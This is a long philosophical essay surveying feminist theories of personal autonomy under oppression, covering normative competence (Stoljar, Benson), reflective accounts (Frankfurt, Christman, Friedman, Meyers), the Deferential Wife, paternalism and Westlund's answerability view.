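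Stoljar's argument also assumes that the women pass the tests, so it needs a woman who knows exactly what she is doing and why. Lee accepts this assumption without going through the tests herself, but it is not obviously true of everyone in a study like Luker's. A woman who hoped that a pregnancy would make her partner propose, but told herself that she had simply been careless, would fail a test of self-knowledge, as George the painter does.

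### Is the norm's falsity enough?

Stoljar's explanation mentions both a false norm and an inability to see that it is false. Lee's reading requires true beliefs, so it implies that a woman who accepts a false norm lacks competence, even if she could easily have discovered her mistake.

Suppose a young woman thinks it improper to plan for sex because everyone she knows has told her so. A friend asks her why, they talk for half an hour, and she changes her mind. It seems more natural to say that she was competent all along but had been mistaken. If competence required true beliefs, she would have become competent only during the conversation, although she used the same abilities throughout.

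Stoljar's wording also suggests that the women's inability to perceive the norm's falsity matters. If accepting a false norm were enough to make someone incompetent, she would not need to mention this inability. Lee herself sometimes describes the account as one about the internal capacity to discern false and oppressive norms. But Lee also reports that Stoljar calls her own theory strongly substantive, which favours Lee's stricter reading because it suggests that the norm's content is supposed to make a direct difference.

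Whether a norm is false probably makes a difference, though a limited one, to whether someone who can't reject it lacks competence. Being unable to see something as false is no defect if it is true. Most of us can't bring ourselves to think that cruelty is admirable, and we are no less competent for it. So Stoljar has to know that a norm is false before she can treat someone's inability to reject it as a failure. Wolf's theory has the same structure, since it requires both that JoJo's values be mistaken and that he be unable to help having them.

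But having true beliefs doesn't guarantee competence. Kidnappers could brainwash a man into believing, correctly, that women and men have equal worth. Yet he might have believed the opposite just as firmly if they had preferred it, and he would have no ability to tell whether his belief was true. The best version of Stoljar's view would therefore require an ability to distinguish better norms from worse ones, and would treat false beliefs as evidence that someone may lack it.

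On this version, Stoljar must also show that internalising the norms itself removed the women's ability to reject them. Luker's interviews may show that some women accepted the norms, but a person can accept a norm and still be able to reject it. Stoljar therefore needs evidence beyond the women's answers, just as Benson needed evidence beyond his student's behaviour for his similar claim.

### Bargaining with other people's norms

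Elizabeth Sperry doubts that Luker's women had all accepted the norms. In *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), she argues that philosophers such as Stoljar and Anita Superson judge people's autonomy from abstract generalisations and pay too little attention to how those people actually decide. Superson calls desires that oppression has distorted "deformed desires". Sperry describes six ways a choice can relate to such desires, with different results for the chooser's autonomy.

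A woman who risks pregnancy to prove her fertility may believe that fertility makes her a real woman, but Lee reports Sperry's argument that she may only know that the men she could marry believe it. Women in the 1960s had strong economic and social reasons to marry, so they had to deal with men's values whether or not they shared them. One of Luker's interviewees had stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex. Sperry calls this "a protest against, rather than a capitulation to, deformed desires". She thinks some of the others simply liked taking risks.

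The woman who bargains seems to recognise her reasons rather well, as does a student who straightens her hair only because her interviewers care about it. Her poor options limit her freedom, but Stoljar would be wrong to call her incompetent.

Lee replies on Stoljar's behalf that Sperry's objection applies to the examples but does not refute the theory. Sperry accepts that a modest number of the women Luker studied may have lacked normative competence. That may be enough for Stoljar's purposes, since a single woman who passed every procedural test and still lacked autonomy would show that the tests were incomplete.

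Sperry concludes that we should prefer procedural or weakly substantive theories, because we can't assess people's autonomy without considering their inner decision-making. Finding out how people decide is good advice, but it doesn't favour procedural theories in particular, because we would also need to know a good deal about how a woman thinks to tell whether she has the capacity to question a norm. Sperry's criticism applies much better to anyone who infers a lack of autonomy directly from a choice, or from the fact that a norm is false. It gives Stoljar another reason to emphasise the women's capacities over the truth of their beliefs.

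### The macho husband

Lee's own objection is that Stoljar's account puts oppressors and the people they oppress in the same position. She borrows the "unregenerate macho male" from Diana Meyers's discussion of self-respect. This man thinks a husband should overpower his wife and sometimes beat her to remind her of her place, and he respects himself for living up to this ideal. He learned it from a sexist society and is blind to his own cruelty, so on Stoljar's account he appears to lack normative competence just as the women in Luker's study do. Lee finds it implausible that he is no more autonomous than they are.

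Lee attributes the difference to the husband's better social position. People may take a woman's use of contraception as proof that she sleeps around, which could ruin her chances of marriage. If the husband stops beating his wife, some of his friends may think he is soft. He has much less to lose by rejecting the norm, and society gives him power over his wife that she doesn't have over him. Lee concludes that he is "less nonautonomous" than the woman, and more liable for what he does.

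One could reply that these are differences in power rather than autonomy. The husband and the woman might be equally bad at judging norms about men and women, while he has far more freedom to act on his judgments. Lee anticipates part of this reply when she says that being an autonomous person overall depends on one's circumstances as well as one's desires. But Stoljar's claim was about preferences. Both could be right if the husband's desire to dominate his wife is as non-autonomous as the woman's desire to prove her fertility, while he has more control over the rest of his life.

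Stoljar could also accept that the two are alike and deny that this excuses the husband. People can demand that he stop, and that he make up for the harm he has done, whatever they think of his autonomy. Lee considers this possibility and objects that it would give a poorer analysis of his social role, but that seems a minor drawback. It is also unclear that her own explanation makes him more liable. He would lose little by giving up violence, but that helps him stop only if he can see some reason to, and he can't if he is truly blind to his cruelty. Wolf would probably have accepted the comparison, since she included male chauvinists among her examples of people who were not fully responsible.

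Those who think competence is an ability have a better reply. Lee describes the husband as blind, but a real man like him would see his wife's injuries and hear her ask him to stop. He presumably knows that it would be wrong for a stronger man to beat him. We may doubt that he is unable to see what is wrong with his violence, just as the students doubted that JoJo was unable to see what is wrong with torture. Perhaps he can see it and prefers not to think about it. If so, he is competent, and he autonomously does something terrible. A woman who has heard all her life that her worth depends on having children may find much less in her daily experience to contradict it. If competence instead requires true beliefs, the husband's false view of marriage is enough to make him incompetent, and this difference between him and the woman disappears.

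## Accounts that require only the agent's own reflection

Many philosophers think that a theory of autonomy should not depend, as Stoljar's does, on knowing which norms are false. They take self-government to mean living by one's own views of what matters, however mistaken, and think the ability to recognise what is really valuable belongs to a theory of good judgment.

Diana Meyers defends this view in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). She thinks theories with built-in values replace autonomy with moral rectitude. She also points out that feminists disagree about values and have changed theirs considerably over time. Anyone who judges autonomy by current feminist values may dismiss a woman's real commitment to a practice feminists dislike, or call someone autonomous for holding approved opinions that she picked up without thinking.

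A strict formalist must reject Benson's condition, even though it does not rule out any particular choice. Knutzen defines "formal" views as those that keep substantive values out of both the choice itself and the capacities and attitudes behind it. On such a view, autonomous agents may have to treat some considerations as reasons, but they need not be able to tell whether these really are reasons. Benson's condition is not formal in this sense, because nobody can say who appreciates the reasons that apply without saying something about which reasons do.

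### Four conditions

Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire that a particular desire lead to action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people act freely on his theory if they act on a desire they want to be moved by and identify with it "wholeheartedly", roughly without ambivalence. The unwilling addict is unfree because he acts on a desire that he wants another desire to override. On this theory, how people came to have their desires does not affect whether they act freely.

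Critics complain that "identify" is ambiguous. If it only means acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, people lack autonomy whenever they act on a trait they don't fully approve of, which they often do.

John Christman holds that a person need not approve of a desire, but she must not feel alienated from it if she reflects on it in light of how she came to have it. A woman who wishes she were less stubborn could still meet this condition, because she may recognise her stubbornness as her own. The person need not actually have reflected in this way, but the imagined reflection has to be free of distorting influences. She must also be competent, which includes being able to reflect critically and to notice conflicts among her beliefs and desires.

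Marilyn Friedman holds that people act autonomously when they act on wants and values that matter deeply to them and that they have endorsed on reflection. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, stresses that on this view, the more someone has endorsed the values behind a choice, the more autonomous the choice is. A person counts as autonomous once she reaches some threshold, which she can do without having examined every value she acts on.

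Meyers makes autonomy depend on a set of skills. In Veltman and Piper she lists seven kinds:

- introspection, to find out what one feels and wants
- communication, to benefit from other people's views and advice
- memory, to recall relevant experiences, including those of others
- imagination, to try out different courses of action and ideas of oneself
- analysis and reasoning, to compare them
- self-nurturing, to keep one's balance and sense of worth after setbacks
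- volition, to resist pressure to conform and to stick to one's goals

The skills have to work together, and people have to use them to consider who they are and what matters to them. Someone might show great creativity and tenacity in raising children who are perfect by others' standards. If she never considers whether this life expresses her own desires, needs and values, Meyers would admire her but not call her autonomous.

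Christman and Meyers thus already require competence, but they define it by how a person reflects, whereas Benson defines it by what she is able to appreciate. Benson's student might know her own feelings, listen to her friends, imagine a life without make-up and reason consistently from the belief that her looks determine her worth. She would then meet most, perhaps all, of Meyers's requirements and still be unable to take seriously the reasons against that belief. Meyers expects such cases to be uncommon because she thinks women with well-developed skills are less likely to go along with oppressive practices, but this prediction is not part of her definition of autonomy.

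Benson classified Meyers's theory as weakly substantive because skills such as self-nurturing bring in values such as self-esteem. Meyers replies that values in a theory may either restrict what people can autonomously choose or describe how they choose. She compares the second role to the experimental method, which rests on values such as accurate data but does not determine what scientists will find.

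This is a fair defence, but Benson could use it too. Meyers objects that normative competence prevents autonomous people from abandoning genuine norms, because it includes true beliefs about which norms are correct. This objection applies to Stoljar's version of competence but not to Benson's, which is a fallible ability.

### The Deferential Wife

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is a standard test for these theories. In the passage Daventry quotes, she buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She moves to another city for his career and considers her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She seldom develops interests or values of her own, and she treats any that she does have as less important than his. She agrees that women are mentally and physically equal to men, but believes that "the proper role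 for a woman is to serve her family", and she is happy and proud to do it well.

Hill's deferential wife passes Frankfurt's test easily. She wants to serve her husband, she is glad that this desire moves her, and Hill describes no inner conflict in her. Her other wants may change whenever her husband's do, but that doesn't matter for the test, because she endorses the desire to please him.

Christman's test depends on how the wife would feel if she thought about how she had learned that women should serve, which Hill does not say. If she would still feel that the belief was hers, as the woman in Benson's objection to Christman did, she is autonomous. If thinking about it would estrange her from her wish to serve, she is not autonomous, even before she has thought about it. She could be happy now in either case, so her happiness does not show whether she passes the test.

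For Friedman, the wife's pride is not enough, because she must also have reflected. The wife's reply to the women's movement suggests that she has, although she may simply have learned what to say. Friedman insists that traditional women's lives can "nonslavishly embody and express values worth caring about". This describes many devoted wives, but perhaps not one who seldom forms values of her own.

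The wife is more likely to fail Meyers's test than the others, because someone who tends not to form her own interests probably makes little use of introspection or imagination when she decides how to live. But another wife might examine her life with all seven skills and still choose to serve, and Meyers would have to call her autonomous.

On Stoljar's theory, both wives lack autonomy if they act on a false norm about women's worth. On Benson's early account, the autonomy of Hill's wife depends on whether she can see her friendships as a reason not to move. If she can, but gives them too little weight, she is competent but mistaken. None of the four reflective theories requires this ability, although imagining what it would be like to stay might lead her to recognise the reason.

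### Do demanding theories disrespect people?

Content-neutral theorists often argue that it is disrespectful to deny that women like this are autonomous. If content-neutral and substantive theories are otherwise about equally convincing, Friedman prefers the content-neutral ones, because a demanding theory will lead people to "regard a greater number of others as failures at personhood" and so to respect fewer of them. She notes that Western cultures have long associated autonomy with a select few, typically successful white men. Christman considers a woman who has accepted a subservient position out of sincere religious devotion, after reflection and without any defect in her reasoning. He thinks denying her autonomy amounts to silencing her.

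Daventry finds this form of argument circular. It may well be disrespectful to deny someone's autonomy when she has it, but one can't use that disrespect to show that a theory is wrong without already knowing that she has it. The argument therefore has to identify who is autonomous before anyone knows what autonomy is.

Daventry considers three features that might mark such people: believing that they run their own lives, having some real ability to guide themselves, and being oppressed. Even content-neutral theorists don't accept the first as sufficient for autonomy. The second deserves credit, but the two sides disagree about whether it deserves the credit due to full autonomy. On the third, a theorist who thinks injustice has damaged a woman's autonomy is criticising the injustice, and Daventry thinks that ignoring the damage to be nice would be patronising. She adds that nobody accuses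 Frankfurt of disrespecting the unwilling addict by calling him unfree.

She also uses Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which means giving people proper weight in deciding how to act, and appraisal respect, which means thinking well of them. Friedman reports that many philosophers think we owe people basic respect for their potential to be autonomous, whether or not they realise it. If so, we owe it to the Deferential Wife on any of these theories. Appraisal respect has to be deserved, and we can't know whether she deserves it for her autonomy until we know what autonomy is.

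Daventry's criticism succeeds against anyone who treats disrespect as evidence that a theory is false. It is less effective against Friedman, who compares theories that are otherwise equally convincing and predicts how people who accept them will behave. People might well take the wife's wishes less seriously after hearing that she is not autonomous, even if no philosopher thinks they should. But that prediction needs evidence about how people behave. It also doesn't help anyone who already finds one kind of theory more convincing, as most participants in this debate do.

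Meyers also objects that demanding theories put the work of fighting injustice on its victims. Each woman in a repressive society would have to find some way around its norms to count as autonomous. Daventry answers that the people who cause or benefit from oppression are at least as obligated to restore its victims' autonomy. She also thinks that victims can have obligations they should never have had to bear, and quotes Carol Hay's remark that "unfair obligations are obligations nonetheless".

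### Protection from interference

The other main argument for content-neutrality concerns paternalism. Christman wants autonomy to give citizens' views weight in determining whether laws are legitimate, and to protect citizens from interference for their own good. If autonomy has these roles, calling the Deferential Wife non-autonomous means officials may override her choices for her benefit. Most people would reject this, whatever they thought of her marriage.

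Daventry replies that having the authority to govern oneself differs from actually governing oneself, and plausibly requires less. Following Marina Oshana, she calls the first political autonomy and the second personal autonomy. One can then use a minimal, content-neutral standard to decide whom the state must leave alone, and a more demanding one to describe what oppression has done to someone. Killmister similarly argues that the capacity for autonomy, rather than its exercise, makes someone a political equal.

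Benson can't easily use Killmister's reply, because his own condition is a capacity. If the student can't appreciate the reasons that bear on her appearance, she can't claim protection for having this ability but failing to use it. Benson would have to tie protection to her general competence, which he thought she had kept. Knutzen suggests a threshold of this sort. Everyone above it would have the same right to make bad choices about their own lives, and it could be low enough to include nearly all adults. This answers Christman's worry that competence theories lead to a sliding scale, with less protection for people who judge less well. Someone would still have to set the threshold, but content-neutral theorists have the same problem, since they also require some competence.

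### Which relational theories Khader's argument reaches

Khader takes the worry about paternalism further. She objects to what she calls socially constitutive theories, on which autonomy partly consists in having better social conditions than oppressed people actually have. On such a theory, two women might come in exactly the same way to endorse being submissive housewives, yet the one whose society would let her leave would be more autonomous. Khader includes Oshana, Catriona Mackenzie, Maud Gauthier-Chung and Stoljar's work from 2014. Despite her title, she does not object to every theory that stresses social relations.

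Khader argues that these theories fail as ideals of character. Her example is Lydia, an attorney and a woman of colour, whose colleagues see her as more competent if she straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and is always agreeable. Complying helps her career but may reinforce the norms. If autonomy means using whatever opportunities bring success in her society, Lydia should comply, and so should subordinate herself. If it means living as one could in a just society, she should act as though nobody would penalise her for refusing, and she will suffer when they do.

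The theories also do badly at limiting paternalism. Oppressed people lack good social conditions by definition, so on these theories they are all less autonomous than the people who dominate them. This weakens the usual objection that coercing them violates their autonomy. Coercion might even seem to increase their autonomy if it gave them new options. Suppose Lydia has come to enjoy straightening her hair, and a reform gives her new options but stops her from doing it. If a theory counts the new options as a gain in autonomy, it is hard to see what she has lost.

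This argument does not apply to theories on which autonomy depends only on the agent's psychology. Khader notes that on Meyers's and Friedman's theories oppressed people may be particularly likely to lack autonomy, because nobody encouraged them to develop the necessary skills, but that this is a contingent fact about their lives. Benson's claim that oppressive socialisation damages competence also describes a contingent effect, since he allows that someone can be oppressed and fully competent. He makes other people's standards part of competence, but does not require those people to treat the agent as an equal. For similar reasons, the argument does not apply to Stoljar's earlier competence theory. Khader's concern about coercion still applies to these theories in a weaker form, whenever they imply that a particular oppressed person is not autonomous.

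She is also suspicious of dividing autonomy into two concepts, as Daventry does, when defenders of socially constitutive theories do it to avoid justifying coercion. She argues that we already have the word "opportunity" for good social conditions and gain nothing by calling them autonomy. This complaint is reasonable for social conditions, but not for the ability to judge reasons, which is much more plausibly part of governing oneself.

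### The manipulated agent

Reflective theories have trouble with people who meet their conditions only because someone else arranged it. Suppose a cult leader uses drugs and hypnosis to give a recruit the desire to obey him. If he does nothing more, she may be horrified by the desire, and Frankfurt can say that she is unfree when it moves her. But if he also makes her want to be moved by it and removes any ambivalence, she has everything Frankfurt requires, even though he controls her more completely.

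One could require her second-order desires to pass a test as well. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the desires used to test them would then need testing themselves, and so on without end. One could end the regress at desires she holds wholeheartedly, but the leader can produce wholeheartedness too.

Christman and Gerald Dworkin respond by adding conditions on the process. Dworkin requires "procedural independence", which excludes coercion and manipulation, and Christman requires that nothing distort the person's reflection. These conditions deal with the case of the recruit, but it is hard to say in general what counts as distortion. We can list drugs and hypnosis without appealing to values, but an upbringing that teaches a girl to measure her worth by her looks is harder to classify. If it distorts her reflection because it leaves her unable to appreciate the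 reasons against what she learned, the account relies on Benson's condition after all. If it does not count as distortion, hypnosis would undermine her autonomy but her upbringing would not, even though both could produce the same unshakable belief.

Formal theories explain something that Benson's condition leaves out. Knutzen imagines an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would refuse a life-saving blood transfusion. There are powerful reasons to honour her wishes if the faith is really hers, but much weaker ones if she has had only a casual interest in it for a couple of weeks or if someone has brainwashed her. She would refuse the transfusion in each case, but the strength of the reasons to honour her refusal depends on how it fits with the rest of her outlook. A doctor could know that she can judge reasons well without knowing whether the refusal fits.

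### Responsibility and ignorance

In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen argues that reflection alone can't explain why autonomous people are responsible for their choices. A choice someone endorses shows what she is like. But we also give people credit for choosing well and think they should live with the results when they choose badly, which seems to require that they have some control over how well they choose. Knutzen compares people who can't appreciate what makes a choice good or bad to "blindfolded dart throwers".

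He uses this to turn the argument from paternalism against formal theories. Suppose that a precocious seven-year-old wants to do something dangerous, and you could stop her. You might learn that she has a settled outlook on life that is truly her own, or that she understands the reasons for and against taking the risk. Her understanding seems a better reason to let her go ahead. If adults have a right to make their own mistakes for the same reason, formal theories leave out an important part of the basis for that right.

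The argument about responsibility depends on a premise that Daventry disputes. She denies that anyone has shown that every conception of autonomy must be closely tied to moral responsibility. She is defending substantive theories against the complaint that they excuse too many women, but her point counts equally against Knutzen, even though he means responsibility for one's life in general. The child's case is harder to dismiss, because Christman himself wants autonomy to explain which people we may not treat paternalistically.

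Knutzen also argues that formal theories don't make clear why autonomy is worth promoting. Parents want their children to have good options and to be able to appreciate them, but it is less obvious why anyone should promote reflective endorsement as such. He admits that competence theorists have a similar problem, since the ability to recognise reasons may not be worth much to people who use it badly. He suggests that the ability is valuable as an opportunity, even if some people waste it, and that a fuller ideal of autonomy might include using it well. Benson would have to rely on the first answer, because he distinguishes self-rule from right rule.

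Knutzen's remaining objection concerns ignorance. A smoker who doesn't know that smoking is dangerous seems less autonomous in smoking than one who does. Another smoker might know the risk but not know what is good for her, or that the danger is a reason to stop. Knutzen thinks she is just as ignorant, and that formal theorists who accept that the first kind of ignorance reduces autonomy must explain why they ignore the second.

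Michael McKenna avoids the problem by denying that either kind matters. In his example, Tal gives his sick friend Daphne medicine from a mislabelled container and poisons her. McKenna says that Tal acts autonomously because he follows his own principle of trying to help people who suffer innocently. Knutzen replies that Tal presumably cares about helping Daphne, not merely about trying to help her.

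But with this reply, formal theorists can explain why Tal's ignorance matters. It defeats something he cares about. A smoker who knows the risks and does not care about her health defeats no aim of her own, so formal theorists can treat her differently. Knutzen could answer that most people want their values to be worth having as well as satisfied. The Deferential Wife presumably wants her view of a woman's proper role to be correct. If it is wrong and she can't see why, her blindness defeats that aim, just as the wrong label defeated Tal's. On this argument, though, she needs the ability to recognise reasons only because she cares about being right, and someone who did not care could be autonomous without it.

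## Accounts that require readiness to answer to others

Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund, in separate work, came to think that a person's attitude to criticism is part of what makes her autonomous. This was a change of mind for Benson, who had first built his account on normative competence. How a person responds when told she is wrong can show whether she cares about being right. She may think again or at least explain herself, or she may shrug and refer the critic to her husband.

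### The physician's wife

Benson revised his view in "Free Agency and Self-Worth" (1994), using a story adapted from the film *Gaslight* (1944). In the film, a husband schemes to make his wife believe she is losing her mind. In Benson's version, the husband is a physician she trusts. He treats her as hysterical, and she comes to believe that she is. Her mind works as well as ever, and she can still reason about what to do and act on her conclusions. But she no longer thinks she is fit to answer for her conduct, and Benson describes her as "quite disengaged from her actions".

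The wife in the film would presumably reject her belief if she found out how she came to have it, so John Christman's historical test could explain what is wrong in her case. The wife in Benson's example trusts her doctor, which is usually sensible, so she could learn the whole history of her belief and find nothing to object to.

The case is just as much of a problem for Benson's early account. Suppose a guest insults the wife's sister at dinner. The wife notices the insult, understands why it is cruel and thinks that somebody should object, so she seems to recognise the reasons perfectly well. But she says nothing, because she takes her own indignation for a symptom.

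Someone who dismisses her own judgments as symptoms can still be critically competent, although a defender of the early account could object that she can't use standards to assess her options. Her distrust is a reasonable response to a diagnosis from a physician she had every reason to trust, and she would have been worse at responding to reasons if she had ignored it. She made a mistake while using her competence, which Benson always allowed competent people to do. So if we agree that she has lost some autonomy, critical competence is not sufficient for autonomy.

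That seems right, although distrusting oneself isn't always a loss. A man who hands over his car keys because he has been drinking governs himself well. But the wife distrusts everything she thinks, including any doubts she might have about her husband.

### Is competence still necessary?

To show that autonomy doesn't require competence, Benson would need a case in which someone can't recognise reasons but still governs herself. The physician's wife isn't such a case, because she keeps her competence throughout.

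The 1994 article comes closer when it discusses people who reject convention or have withdrawn from society. They may not know or care about the norms by which others would judge them, so they can't answer to those others. Benson thought that this "in no way has to threaten their freedom", because free agents need only regard themselves as competent to answer the demands they think others might appropriately make. In 1990 he had tied competence to the standards of the people around the agent, which a hermit who had never learned how to behave at dinner would fail to meet.

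But the hermit may be very good at recognising reasons. He knows when to store wood, and he may understand exactly what he gives up by living alone. His case shows that autonomy doesn't require competence in conventional norms, which is a much weaker conclusion than that it doesn't require competence in recognising reasons.

The stronger conclusion needs a case of someone who is wrongly confident of their competence. A man with advanced dementia might sign away his house with no doubt that he could account for doing so, although he no longer understands what a house is worth. Few people would say that he governs himself when he signs. Benson can agree, because he required other conditions besides the sense of worth, including working powers of reflection. He did not say how much of the old competence those powers include.

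The revision also changes what Benson can say about the student in his 1991 example. She feels bad about herself, but if a friend asked why she spends so much on her looks, she might explain without doubting that she was the right person to ask. On the later view, she could then be fully autonomous. Benson accepted results like this and came to reject Natalie Stoljar's claim that people who act on oppressive norms lack autonomy. But his later view doesn't explain what the student has lost, which was the point of the example.

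### Claiming authority

In his chapter "Taking Ownership: Authority and Voice in Autonomous Agency" (2005), Benson asks what makes an action fully the agent's own, beyond her doing it intentionally. He answers that she takes ownership of it. Pisani explains in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy* (2024) that this means claiming the authority to speak for one's intentions and conduct in the face of potential criticism. Anyone who criticises an action is asking the agent for her reasons, and Benson thinks this puts her in a special position to reply.

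She can claim this authority without saying anything. A woman may authorise her partner to act for her by treating him as having that authority, and Benson thinks she can authorise herself in the same way. But she has to treat herself as worthy of it. The physician's wife doesn't, because she regards her husband as the person who knows what her behaviour means.

On this view, a woman can claim authority even if her whole town thinks she is a fool, though the town's contempt may eventually wear her down. Social relations therefore affect autonomy mainly by affecting how people see themselves.

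Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, calls his theory weakly substantive because it requires these attitudes to oneself. He denies that autonomous people must think of themselves as everyone's equals, so his theory may allow that Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is fully autonomous. She has a ready answer for feminists and is proud of how she lives, and she may feel entitled to speak for herself while thinking that her own wishes matter less than her husband's. Wilson (2020), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Respect*, instead reads Benson as denying her full autonomy because she thinks she lacks the standing to account for her choices. Wilson's own theory counts against her autonomy more clearly, since it requires people to respect themselves as beings whose plans and desires matter as much as anyone else's.

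Pisani objects that Benson makes autonomy reactive, because an agent whose action is never challenged has no occasion to take ownership of it, and a mere disposition to reply can't make it hers. This objection underrates the ways people claim authority without saying anything. A woman who runs her shop without asking anyone's permission seems to be claiming authority already, even if no customer ever complains.

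Pisani's other objection is more serious. Suppose a man gives in to pressure from a religious leader and does something he doesn't want to do, but later stands up to critics and takes ownership of it. Benson held that ownership doesn't depend on whether the action expressed the agent's values, or on whether he would have done it after informed reflection. Pisani concludes that, on this view, the man's action would become autonomous after the fact. Nothing he says later can change how far he was in control at the time, though he may well be right to answer for what he did and to apologise if it hurt someone. Readiness to answer looks here more like part of responsibility than of self-government. *Answerability*, a chapter on Westlund's related theory, likewise argues that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

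### Two fundamentalist women

Westlund's theory concerns whether someone holds herself to the demand for an answer, not whether she feels entitled to give one. Her paper "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009) starts from people whom theories of reflection wrongly count as autonomous. Michael Bratman, for instance, thinks people govern themselves if they act on higher-order policies, because such policies hold their lives together over time. But a woman might adopt a policy of strict exercise because she is depressed about her weight. Westlund thinks we would still want to say, "That's the depression speaking, not you!" even if the policy organised her life for years.

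She says the same of "deeply deferential" people, whose only basis for deferring to someone is itself deferential. If you ask a deeply deferential wife why she moved house, she gives her husband's reasons. If you ask why his reasons should settle the matter, she gives his opinion on that too. Wieland similarly observes in *The Abnegated Self* that people who have lost contact with their own agency can give reasons for what they do, but the reasons are someone else's.

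Criticism doesn't affect either the depressed woman or the deferential wife. Westlund therefore argues that autonomy requires a disposition to hold oneself answerable "to external critical perspectives on one's action-guiding commitments". An autonomous woman needn't have examined every desire she acts on. Her critics can be imaginary, and she doesn't owe an explanation to everyone who asks for one.

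Westlund illustrates the condition with two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is ready to respond to other people's criticisms, even if they don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. She is arguing against Marina Oshana, who requires autonomous people to have real power over their own lives and so denies that a woman living under the Taliban could be autonomous, however sincerely she accepted her situation. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that the two philosophers reach conflicting conclusions about this "Taliban woman", and claims that people in the West have wildly exaggerated the oppression of Islamist women. This is a useful caution because Westlund's two women are hypothetical, so they show what her theory implies but not how many real women resemble either of them.

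The paper was one of two discussed in a 2011 symposium in the journal *Symposia on Gender, Race and Philosophy*, with comments from Benson, Christman, James Rocha and Stoljar. Stoljar observed that both women regard their faith as essential to who they are, so it is implausible that the first woman's values are more truly her own. Westlund accepted this in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011). She had sometimes presented answerability as what makes a desire one's own, but she now thought that a person could have autonomy without authenticity, or authenticity without autonomy.

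### Sifting reasons and owing answers

After a long argument, a woman may return to exactly the values she had before, and they were hers all along. If being answerable for her values doesn't make them more her own, it must contribute something else. Christman suggested that it is a form of competence, and that someone who can't answer for her values lacks "the ability to sift properly through the reasons available to her". This brings Westlund's condition close to the one Benson started with.

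Christman thought this reading created a problem for Westlund, who wanted autonomy to be relational in itself. If the purpose of answering critics is to give our values a better foundation, a machine programmed to ask the right questions would do just as well as a person. Westlund even allows imaginary critics, who aren't other people either. But if she insists that relations with others matter for some further reason, she seems to rely on an ideal of social life about which reasonable people disagree. Pisani also doubts that imaginary critics provide real dialogue, since nobody would claim to have settled an important question with a friend by imagining the conversation.

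Westlund replied that answerability involves more than sifting reasons. A deeply deferential woman may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, and might even excel at it as a barrister. But she doesn't expect herself to do this for her own commitments, so when someone questions her obedience at home, she doesn't feel that she owes a reply. Westlund concluded that if answerability is a competence, it is a normative one, similar to what Stephen Darwall calls "second-personal" competence, the ability to take part in making and meeting demands. This also explains why answerability is relational, since an expectation is something one person holds another, or herself, to.

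Westlund is right that having an ability differs from feeling bound to use it. The barrister resembles the physician's wife in this respect, although the wife thinks she is unfit to answer and the barrister thinks the question isn't hers to answer. But the reply shows only that the ability to sift reasons is not enough for autonomy, so Christman could still be right that it is necessary. Someone who felt bound to answer every critic but could not tell a good objection from a bad one might change her mind after every conversation or never change it, and neither would seem much like self-government.

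### Can answerability stay neutral?

Westlund wanted a condition that takes no stand on how people should live, but Benson doubted that she had found one. People who hold themselves answerable apply a standard to themselves, and people disagree about such standards. A nun might think that her vow of obedience settles the matter and that she owes nobody further explanation. Westlund also has to distinguish legitimate challenges from illegitimate ones. Benson also thought that people have to see themselves as competent and worthy to answer before they can hold themselves answerable. He didn't regard any of this as a defect. He thought an account could avoid perfectionism, which here means building a particular ideal of the good life into autonomy, without being purely formal.

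Westlund replied that autonomous people have to be answerable but need not believe in answerability. A man who resents the idea that he ever owes anyone a response can still be autonomous if he holds himself answerable for that opinion. She compared this with theories of reflective endorsement, which don't require anyone to endorse the theory itself.

She agreed that severe self-doubt can undermine autonomy, but pointed out that this is true on almost any theory. Formal theories may therefore be more substantive than their defenders thought, which did not worry her as long as they remain distinct from strongly substantive ones. She was reluctant to require a separate belief in one's own worth. She suggested that holding oneself answerable is already a form of self-respect, and that someone with a very low opinion of her own importance might have it.

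This is a good defence of the theory's tolerance, since the theory doesn't restrict what people may value. It deals less well with the question of which challenges are legitimate. Suppose the first fundamentalist woman will discuss her faith with her sisters but not with a foreign journalist. She may be failing to answer, or reasonably declining an impertinent question, depending on which norms for challenging people are correct. Westlund says that these norms are open to argument like any others. That may be so, but until someone settles the argument we can't say whether the woman meets the condition. Westlund's account has trouble explaining whose questions an agent must be ready to answer, much as Benson's early account had trouble explaining whose standards an agent must be able to apply.

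### People who defend oppressive norms well

The theory seems to give the wrong result for people who are good at defending the norms that oppress them. Rocha argued in the symposium that some women might absorb sexist values so thoroughly that they could defend them "against all comers", and that Westlund would have to call these women autonomous. He thought this made it very hard to describe the harm done to them, since they don't see themselves as harmed even though their own values count against their worth.

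Rocha added the case of Clayton Bigsby, a character in a sketch by the comedian Dave Chappelle. Bigsby is a blind white supremacist who has written scores of books defending his views and doesn't know that he is black. Rocha expected that Bigsby would lose all his self-respect on finding out, but would still be fully able to defend his beliefs.

Westlund denied that Bigsby is autonomous, because he can't entertain the possibility that he is wrong. Her condition requires a kind of humility, an openness to finding that one can't defend a commitment in the end. It has never required people to win arguments. So someone with an answer to everything may be less answerable than someone who hesitates, and a fluent defender who doesn't listen doesn't meet the condition.

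A fluent defender who does listen is a harder case for these accounts. The first fundamentalist woman might hear her critics out, admit when they have made a clever point and promise to think about it, but still weigh every objection by the norm she grew up with. If someone said that she could have studied medicine, she would hear an invitation to be selfish. She would be sincerely open to changing her mind, but no objection would ever have any force for her.

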